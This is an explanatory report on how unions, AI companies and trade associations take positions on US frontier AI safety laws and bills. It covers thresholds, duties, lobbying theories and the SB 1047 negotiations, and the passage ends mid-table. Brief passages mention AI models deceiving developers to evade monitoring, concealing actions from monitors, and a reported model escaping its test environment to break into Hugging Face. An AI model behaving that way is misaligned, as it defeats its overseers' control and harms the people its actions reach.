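# Labour and industry positions on binding safety laws for frontier AI developers

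## What frontier AI laws require and who takes a position on them

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties are binding, so a company that ignores one risks a fine, a lawsuit or a government order. Developers also make voluntary safety commitments, which they can drop when they choose. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws. Congress has only bills, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

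Unions, AI companies and business associations lobby on these laws, and an organisation may support one duty in a bill while opposing another. Its position usually depends on whom the bill covers and what it would require of them.

### Where the line falls

A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. Legislators identify such models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build the model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. California's SB 53 uses it, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Compute is a crude stand-in for danger,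 but a company knows the figure in advance, before there is a model to test.

Most texts add a financial threshold so that the heavier duties fall on firms that can carry them. Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft released in June, based its thresholds on revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer needed more than $50 million, counting its affiliates, and a "large frontier developer" needed more than $500 million. SB 53 uses the same $500 million threshold.

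The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, dropped the $500 million figure. Any company above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever it earns. Two higher tiers depend on totals over the preceding 36 months:

- a large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

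Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The change matters most for laboratories with rich investors and few customers. Suppose a laboratory earns $200 million a year and spends $2 billion. It falls short of the large tier under the June draft but is well inside it under the July bill, with $600 million of revenue and $6 billion of spending over three years. It would still be outside the top tier, because a company has to meet both tests to be included, and it could stay outside however much its investors put in.

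The compute threshold could also miss dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, adjust the thresholds as algorithms and hardware advance, but only upwards. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover it.

The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would cover systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold would rise. The Secretary of Homeland Security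 would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

These bills cover a narrow class of harm. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

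### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

Publication is the lightest duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, which is its plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. The plan would have to cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model itself), and how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, would also have to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details, but they would have to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version.

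Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The 72-hour limit was 15 days in the June draft, as it is in SB 53. Incidents include the theft of model weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

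Whistleblower protection lets employees raise problems that a company would rather not report. The June draft would bar an employer from dismissing, demoting or harassing a worker who reports an AI violation to a regulator, to Congress or to a superior. A worker who won a case would get the job back, double back pay and legal costs, and these rights could not be waived in an employment contract. Contractors and former employees would also be covered. An "AI violation" means a breach of federal law, so a worker who reports a reckless but legal practice would be protected only if they reasonably believed it was illegal. SB 53 is broader in this respect because it protects reports of catastrophic danger as well as breaches of the statute, but it covers only employees whose job is to handle such risks. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

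A compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework will pass. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act requires large frontier developers to get a compliance audit once a year from a firm in which they have no financial interest and whose fee does not depend on the result. Very large frontier developers also need an adequacy assessment at least every six months from an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

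After an adverse assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe the corrections it has made or intends to make, and the verification organisation then has seven days to judge them. It is unclear whether the developer must follow the organisation's advice. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for missing reports and refused access, but not for ignoring advice, and it leaves the Under Secretary to set out in regulations when corrective action becomes mandatory. The July bill narrowed the group that faces an adequacy assessment, since the June draft would have required both kinds of check for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

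The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to maintain the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down, whether or not the company ever used that capability. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), pointed to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

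Some bills would let the government restrict a model. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident", with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The term covers at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but also events that hurt nobody, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act earlier, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would normally last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Orders could cover training and internal use as well as release. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

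In return, companies would get a limit on federal power. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency section. The Commerce Department had recently used export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a method that Rep. Ted Lieu's office called awkward. A developer facing an order under the new section could demand a hearing within weeks and, once the order became final, challenge it in court.

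Licensing would require a company to get permission before it acts. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, not developers. A large frontier developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or deploying a frontier model, but the bill does not explicitly give the Under Secretary power to reject a proper filing. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled in September 2026 would create a licensing system for developers. Developers of advanced AI would need a federal charter and federal approval before each public release, and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

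The same bill would also permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Public accounts differ slightly on what counts as superintelligent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Scripps News, reporting on the unveiling later that month, described the test as exceeding human performance across most tasks, which would leave out a system that only matches it. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters.

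Broad agreement extends roughly as far as auditing requirements. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told a conference in September that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already drew support from both large AI developers and safety advocates, Saxena reported.

### The main US laws and bills

SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024, was the first major attempt at a frontier law in the United States. It would have imposed heavier requirements than the later California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, which rely mostly on publication and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists those two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

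| Law or bill | Date | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
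| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Large developers, on lines close to SB 53's | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Frontier developers | Duties on catastrophic risk, in the field that the FRONTIER Act would take over | State law |
| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; more duties above $500 million | Framework, incident reports within 15 days, twice-yearly outside audits, whistleblower protection; most duties lapse after three years | Its sponsors split it into 11 bills |
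| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Three tiers above 10^26 operations | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours, audits, emergency orders | In House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | $100 million in compute and $500 million in revenue | Shutdown capability, incident reports within 15 days, emergency orders | Introduced in the House |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Unveiled September 2026 | Developers of advanced AI | Pause, federal charter and approval, ban on superintelligence | Long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress |

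According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, the bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing there in November, and that the pieces of the June package could be recombined into one bill eligible for a floor vote in December.

Two more federal efforts were at an earlier stage that month, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for discovering and controlling AI agents. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a 2023 bill, drafts of which would reportedly make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models.

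### Development rules and deployment rules

Nearly everything in the table is a development rule, meaning it governs how a company builds, tests and secures a model. One example is a requirement that a developer test whether its model helps with bioweapons. Deployment rules govern the use of AI systems, and they can apply to companies that have never trained a model. For example, a state might require a warehouse operator to tell staff that software sets their quotas, or to have a human review a dismissal that an algorithm recommended.

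Unions have worked mostly on deployment rules, because their members usually encounter AI when an employer uses it on them or in place of them. Frontier laws do little for those members directly. A company could automate ten thousand jobs in a day without creating a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, because job losses are not injuries or property damage. The June draft had a separate title on the workforce, but its frontier safety rules cover workers mainly as possible whistleblowers.

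The distinction has also been used to object to frontier laws. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Supporters of development rules can answer that some dangers, such as theft of model weights or loss of control over a system inside the laboratory, arise before a model has any customers.

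The line between developing a model and using it is awkward to draw in a statute. The June draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, namely setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model counts as the developer of the result. A hospital chain that adapted a commercial model to its own records in this way would therefore be a developer, although most people would call it a user. The FRONTIER Act also blurs the line, since its audits and emergency orders apply to a developer's internal use of its own models.

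Both federal texts would displace state rules on AI development and leave most rules on use in place, so their wording affects many state laws. The June draft would have displaced more than safety statutes. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would displace AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, the state's law on watermarking AI content.

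### Unions, companies and trade associations

A union is an organisation of workers that bargains with employers over pay and conditions and lobbies for laws its members want. A union federation, such as the AFL-CIO, is a group of unions. The member unions do most of the bargaining, while the federation lobbies for all of them. This can be difficult when one union's members build data centres and another's fear the AI systems that run in them.

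Among companies, frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have the most at stake. A company's position is the one it takes in its own name, which its staff may not share. For example, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders and Casar ban told the Associated Press that he was not speaking for his employer.

Trade associations lobby for their member companies. Some, such as TechNet, represent the technology industry, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents business in general. An association's members can include both a frontier developer that would have duties under a bill and a retailer that only buys AI services and would have none, so the association's letter on the bill does not necessarily give the view of any one member.

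Advocacy groups also lobby on frontier AI bills, and are sometimes the only organisations on record. Rep. Ted Lieu's office listed Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, but no union, AI company or trade association.

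## How unions, companies and trade associations arrive at a position

The internal process that produces an organisation's letter on a bill limits what the letter can contain. A company can settle its view in a meeting, but union officers work within policies that elected delegates adopt, and trade association staff need their members' consent.

### Unions

Most large American unions make policy at a convention, where delegates from local branches vote on resolutions. Local branches or the national executive board submit the resolutions, a committee usually sorts and merges them, and the delegates debate the ones it sends to the floor. The officers then follow the adopted resolutions until the next convention, which may be years away, and the executive board decides matters the resolutions don't cover.

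AFSCME, a union of state and local government workers, held its convention in Chicago in August 2026. The union's international executive board and Local 1181, a branch in Washington State, sponsored Resolution 77, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026). Its "whereas" clauses list complaints, for example that public employers call AI a management right to avoid bargaining over it. Its "resolved" clauses instruct the union to insist that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning that an employer has to negotiate over it. They also instruct the union to oppose letting AI make decisions that determine people's rights, seek taxes on the AI industry to pay for retraining, and oppose federal preemption of state and local AI rules.

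None of these instructions deals with model training, audits or catastrophic risk, so the union's lobbyists would have to work out how they apply to the FRONTIER Act. Read literally, the resolution's preemption clause calls for the union to oppose the bill, because the bill would displace state rules on AI development. But the bill would leave most state rules on AI use in place, and those matter most to AFSCME's members. The resolution rules out little besides an unconditional endorsement, so the officers could reasonably oppose the bill, ask for a different preemption section, or save their effort for something else.

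Under Resolution 2026.30, *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026), the Washington State Labor Council, the AFL-CIO's state federation, would lobby for a right to bargain over AI and for limits on electronic monitoring. If affected unions asked, it would also take the resolution's terms to labour-backed officials who employ public workers, including the governor. The council would ask the AFL-CIO to consider pressing for federal trade-adjustment money to cover workers who lose their jobs to AI. One of the resolution's closing aims is to build workers' voice into AI research and development, which is the closest it comes to a rule on AI development.

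AI is one of many issues on the national agenda of the AFL-CIO. The federation's June 2026 convention in Minneapolis put its call for AI guardrails inside a resolution on industrial policy, according to People's World's *Major resolutions passed by AFL-CIO reflect strong, growing labor movement* (2026), an opinion piece by an organiser for the Communist Party's labour commission. Member unions shape the result by submitting and backing resolutions, as the Machinists and Steelworkers did on shipbuilding. The piece also notes that some subjects its author cared about never came up. An affiliate that wants a national position on frontier AI has to write one and find allies for it.

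### Trade associations

A trade association's staff usually take a bill to a committee of lobbyists and lawyers from member companies, circulate a draft letter, and revise it until no important member objects. Contested questions go to the board. Members can stop paying dues, so the staff have good reason to cut any sentence that a large member rejects.

Suppose an association has three members that all want preemption. A frontier developer opposes outside audits, a retailer that buys AI services wants outside audits of the models it relies on, and a cloud company does not care about audits. The association's letter will ask for a single national standard and leave out audits, even though two of the three members have firm views on them. Silence in such a letter may therefore reflect disagreement among members rather than indifference.

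The economist Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, cites a finding by the political scientist V. O. Key that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members paid nearly 50 per cent of the costs. Those members presumably had more say than the rest. *What Makes Reform Happen* (1983), an article in the policy magazine *Regulation*, observed that small groups with intense interests and basic agreement organise more easily than large groups with important disagreements. An association of five AI developers should therefore be able to write a detailed letter on audit standards, while a general business federation probably could not.

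### Companies

In a company, policy staff read the bill and ask lawyers and engineers what it would cost. Executives decide the company's position, since taking one publicly can affect relations with the government, investors and staff. Lobbyists then take the position to legislators. *Capitol Hill Climbing*, by the commentator cainhillier, describes how lobbyists brief congressional staff, suggest changes to technical definitions and draft text, and tell their clients which members are receptive. A company may soften or harden its position after hearing what is achievable.

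Definitions are a good target for lobbying because a small change can move a company in or out of a bill's scope. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only companies that meet two tests. If a rival's lobbyist persuaded the sponsors to require only one, a heavily funded laboratory with few customers would have to hire a licensed assessor.

Federal law requires companies to register and report quarterly if they spend more than $16,000 a quarter on in-house lobbying or $3,500 on an outside firm, according to *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026). Of the 836 companies in that study's sample, 651 filed at least one report between 2008 and 2025. The reports list spending and the subjects lobbied on, but companies do not have to disclose which side they took.

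### What a legislature records

State legislatures are better places than Congress to find organisations' positions on bills. In California, organisations send letters to the committee hearing a bill, and committee staff list the supporters and opponents in their published analysis. In Illinois, people file witness slips that record them as proponents, opponents or having no position. Congress keeps no comparable register, so evidence on federal bills comes mostly from letters and from endorsement lists that sponsors publish.

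| Position | Message to the sponsor | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Support | We back the bill as it stands | Helps the sponsor win over undecided legislators; gives up most of the organisation's bargaining power |
| Support if amended | We will back it if you make these changes | Improves a bill that the organisation would like to see pass |
| Neutral | We will not work for or against it | Often closes a deal in which the sponsor has removed an objectionable clause |
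| Oppose unless amended | We will fight it until you make these changes | Makes refusal costly while leaving a way to settle |
| Oppose | No likely change would win us over | Aims to defeat the bill or to build the case for a veto |

Two organisations can ask for the same changes to a bill, one taking the position "support if amended" and the other "oppose unless amended". If the sponsor refuses, the first withholds its help, while the second starts lobbying legislators against the bill. A sponsor with votes to spare can ignore the offer of support more safely than the threat of opposition. This gives organisations an incentive to sound more hostile than they are, at least early on.

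A position also applies to a particular version of a bill. If the sponsor accepts half of the changes an organisation requested, the organisation has to decide whether that is enough and send a new letter. The old letter can give the wrong impression of its position for months. Counting the names on each side is an unreliable measure of support, because a union federation's letter may represent dozens of unions, while a company's represents only that company.

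### Theories that predict positions

Olson asked which groups lobby at all. If a change in the law is worth V to a group and a campaign for it costs C, a member who receives a fraction f of the benefit will pay for the campaign alone only if f × V is greater than C. For example, if a weaker audit rule is worth $100 million in total to five developers, split equally, and a campaign costs $5 million, each developer gains $20 million and any of them would pay for the campaign. If a rule on automation is worth the same total to a million call-centre workers, each gains $100 and none of them would pay for a $5 million campaign alone.

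Large groups therefore need compulsion, or some separate benefit that only members receive. Olson argued that unions usually survive through some form of compulsory membership, and that their lobbying is a by-product of their other activities. On this account a union can fund lobbying on AI, but its priorities will follow the bargaining that brings in its dues. The theory explains advocacy groups less well. ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, though nobody in those groups stands to gain financially from a shutdown button. Olson conceded in a footnote that his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious organisations.

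The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked how a policy distributes its costs and benefits, and whether each falls on a few people or is spread thinly over many. Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a set of teaching slides, arranges the four combinations in a grid. Applied to AI, they come out roughly as follows:

- client politics, where a few gain and many pay, as with state subsidies for data centres;
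- entrepreneurial politics, where a few pay and many gain, as with a safety rule for frontier developers;
- interest-group politics, where both sides are concentrated, as when warehouse workers and their employers fight over software that sets quotas;
- majoritarian politics, where both are spread out, as with AI lessons in schools paid for from general taxation.

Wilson's scheme predicts that frontier developers will resist safety rules, and that such rules will pass only if a politician or campaigner stirs up a public whose members each have little at stake. It doesn't easily explain why some developers support a safety bill. Part of the explanation is that the scheme, as Gustavsson pointed out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), classifies changes in policy, so its result depends on the starting point. Compared with no regulation, the FRONTIER Act would concentrate costs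 on a few companies, but compared with a growing set of state laws, it would also give them a concentrated benefit by displacing those laws.

Companies can want regulation because it benefits them. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry may seek subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, price-fixing, and rules that hold back substitutes or help complementary products. Stigler's examples included building trade unions, which had used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. He tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were long and trucks threatened railways less.

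On this view, leading AI developers will favour duties that newcomers cannot afford. Rules may also favour large firms without anyone intending it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's point that drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking rules weigh more heavily on small firms because large ones carry the fixed costs more easily.

The FRONTIER Act fits Stigler's theory poorly, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, said it targeted a "handful of companies" rather than start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Stigler did expect politics to favour small firms within an industry. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received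 quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. But this is a qualification to his theory, and it does not explain a bill designed mainly around exemptions for small firms. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket called overclaiming the most notable weakness of Stigler's article.

Wilson also doubted that only companies capture regulators. He wrote in 1980 that if airlines will try to capture an aviation agency, teachers will try to capture the Department of Education (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the point to a central AI regulator, which would attract lawyers, educators, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. On this view, unions could capture a regulator themselves, as well as be harmed when others do.

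Bruce Yandle's theory explains alliances between groups that support the same law for different reasons. Bootleggers and Baptists both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the closures brought them customers. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, Yandle recalled his surprise as a government economist in the 1970s that industry representatives sometimes feared losing costly rules. He thought that industry and labour both wanted protection from competition, technological change and losses that threatened profits and jobs. In frontier AI, the Baptists would be safety advocates. Candidates for the bootleggers include audit firms that would sell the required assessments, developers that want preemption, and unions whose members gain if automation slows down.

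Almost every supporter of a law gains something from it, so the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is easy to fit after the event. Yandle later called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. One way to test it is to see who still supports a bill after the clause they profit from is removed. A company that supports a safety bill only while it contains preemption will usually move to "oppose unless amended" in its letters when that clause is removed.

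### Evidence on AI lobbying

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in nine.

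Contrary to Stigler's prediction, most of the experts worried that rules would be too weak or absent, not that they would be strict and shut out competitors. Some cited industry efforts to raise the compute threshold in the EU AI Act so that it covered fewer models. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy. These are informed impressions from a small sample, and they predate all the state frontier laws.

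In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the final EU AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The count includes only tactics that journalists reported, and less visible ones, such as a lobbyist's edit to a definition, would rarely be reported. It also doesn't measure how often a tactic changed a rule.

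Access is easier to measure than influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the US Senate's 2023–2024 "Oversight of AI" hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Open consultations can draw a different mix of participants. In Australia's, individuals sent 36 per cent of the responses and companies 23.7 per cent, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). That paper compared three countries and attributed much of the variation to how each government asked for comments.

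The largest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), collected 13,698 comments to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related requests and proposed rules, removed short submissions and mass mailings, and extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as companies, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and universities 2.4 times as many. This suggests that companies do not win by flooding regulators with technical material. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which companies make their case informally and their associations supply the legal argument.

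Citations are a weak measure of influence, though. Tran and colleagues point to the industry's advantages in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Their six categories of commenter do not include unions, so their results cannot be used to compare labour with business.

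### Five organisations and one bill

This section compares the theories on a single case, with a hypothetical bill that has the FRONTIER Act's tiers and preemption section, and five invented organisations: three laboratories called Alder, Birch and Cedar, an electricians' union and a call-centre union. The laboratories' revenue and spending are totals for the past 36 months, as in the bill.

| Organisation | What the bill requires of it | Expected position |
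|---|---|---|
| Alder, whose largest model is below 10^26 operations | Nothing | Neutral |
| Birch, above 10^26, with $600 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; also a safety framework and yearly audit if it has spent $1 billion on AI development | Support if its spending is below $1 billion, otherwise oppose unless amended |
| Cedar, above 10^26, with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in spending | All of the above, plus an outside assessment every six months | Support if amended |
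| Electricians' union | Nothing | No position |
| Call-centre union | Nothing | Oppose unless amended if its convention has rejected preemption, otherwise no position |

Stigler's theory suggests that Alder should support a bill that burdens its larger rivals, but the gain is small and Alder may want to train a bigger model next year. It could also plausibly cross the bill's threshold by fine-tuning another developer's large open model, because the original training run counts towards it. Its lobbyist would probably ask for a clearer definition and otherwise stay out of the debate.

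Birch's position depends on its spending. Its revenue has averaged $200 million a year over three years, well under the $500 million at which California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties. If Birch has spent $1.5 billion, the federal bill would require a framework and an audit that California does not, and preemption would relieve it of very little. If the framework and audit cost any company $5 million a year, they would take 2.5 per cent of Birch's average annual revenue and 0.25 per cent of Cedar's, which illustrates Peltzman's point about fixed costs. In that case, Birch would ask the sponsors to restore the $500 million threshold from their June draft. If Birch has spent only $800 million, it would owe only reports and could support the bill at little cost.

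Cedar is one of the few companies in the top tier, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts at roughly five. Wilson's scheme predicts that a company in this position will oppose the bill, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* did report industry pushback against the audits in the June draft. But Cedar already has to publish a safety framework in California, so part of the cost is not new. The bill would also give it one set of rules on auditing and incident reports, and limit the government's power to restrict its models by other means. Conditional support is therefore more likely, with requests to narrow the assessor's access and the emergency powers.

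Cedar also has its own reason to keep lobbying. Raising the revenue threshold from $5 billion to $7 billion would move Cedar into the tier below, and the new Under Secretary could do this by regulation after the bill passed. The bigger developers would gain nothing from the change, so Cedar could not count on their help.

The electricians' union has members who build data centres, so frontier models are something like a complementary product in Stigler's sense. An emergency order under the bill would stop a model for weeks or months but would not directly stop construction, so the union has little reason to spend money supporting or opposing the bill. It would probably oppose a bill that paused frontier development altogether, because that would threaten its members' work.

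The call-centre union is a poor fit for the role of Yandle's bootlegger. Delaying new models would protect its members' jobs, but the bill's audits would not hold up a model that replaced those members, because job losses do not count as a catastrophic risk. The bill would also leave most state laws on the use of AI in place, such as one requiring companies to tell callers when they are talking to a machine. The union would save its lobbying budget for those laws unless its convention had adopted a policy against preemption. If it had, its officers would have to ask the sponsors to let states go further, and they might offer to drop their opposition in exchange for advance notice of automation or money for retraining.

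## How support and opposition shaped the state laws

The best evidence on how lobbying affects frontier AI law comes from the bargaining over four state bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, while California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 became law. Most of the changes with a known source came from companies, business groups, legislative committees or governors. Unions backed both California bills, but there is little sign that they changed the wording. Requirements for outside audits were dropped from SB 53 and the RAISE Act amid industry opposition, then passed in Illinois with the support of two companies that would have to comply with them.

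### California SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a bill's sponsors promote it from outside the legislature.

Under the early text, a developer had to decide before training a model whether the developer could rule out dangerous capabilities. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If not, it needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. It also could not release the model while there was an unreasonable risk that somebody could use it to cause a disaster, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

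The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard the bill in April. Its staff wrote that many technology companies and labour organisations supported it, but they listed only one union body, the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity. The other supporters were mostly safety groups and small AI firms. Nine business associations opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. They argued that federal agencies were already writing standards, and that the bill required developers to declare a model safe before training it, when they could not test it until it was trained. Committee staff replied that this misread the bill, because a developer unable to give that assurance could still train the model with safeguards in place.

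The same objection came up again in June and, oddly, led to stricter rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the Chamber of Commerce's complaint and agreed that the test came too early. But it responded by removing the exemption for models that a developer had certified as safe, so every covered developer would owe the full set of duties. From 2028, a developer would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before it could use or release a covered model. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript on CalMatters.

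The California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members work mainly in health care, public services and building services, was on the June list of supporters. The committee's summary of arguments in support quotes advocacy groups and a coalition of start-ups, but not the union. The Iron Workers were no longer listed, but they had probably just not sent the Assembly a new letter, since the Future of Life Institute, a safety group that had argued for a stronger bill in April, was missing too.

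The opposition had grown to 19 associations, including groups for land title insurers and fuel retailers, whose members would have had no duties under the bill. Two more, including the software association BSA, opposed it unless amended. None of the large AI developers was listed as a supporter or an opponent.

Anthropic set out its position on 23 July in a letter headed "support if amended" to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if the legislature made every change it proposed. Its main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company over the contents of its safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought that nobody yet knew the best safety practices and that a state agency might enforce the wrong ones. It wanted developers to write their own plans, publish them,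 be honest about them, and share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published on a site that promoted the bill, the amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and removed the perjury provision. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that they also removed the Frontier Model Division, leaving a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would no longer count as its developer.

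The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill and with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, though another agency took over some of its powers | No such body |
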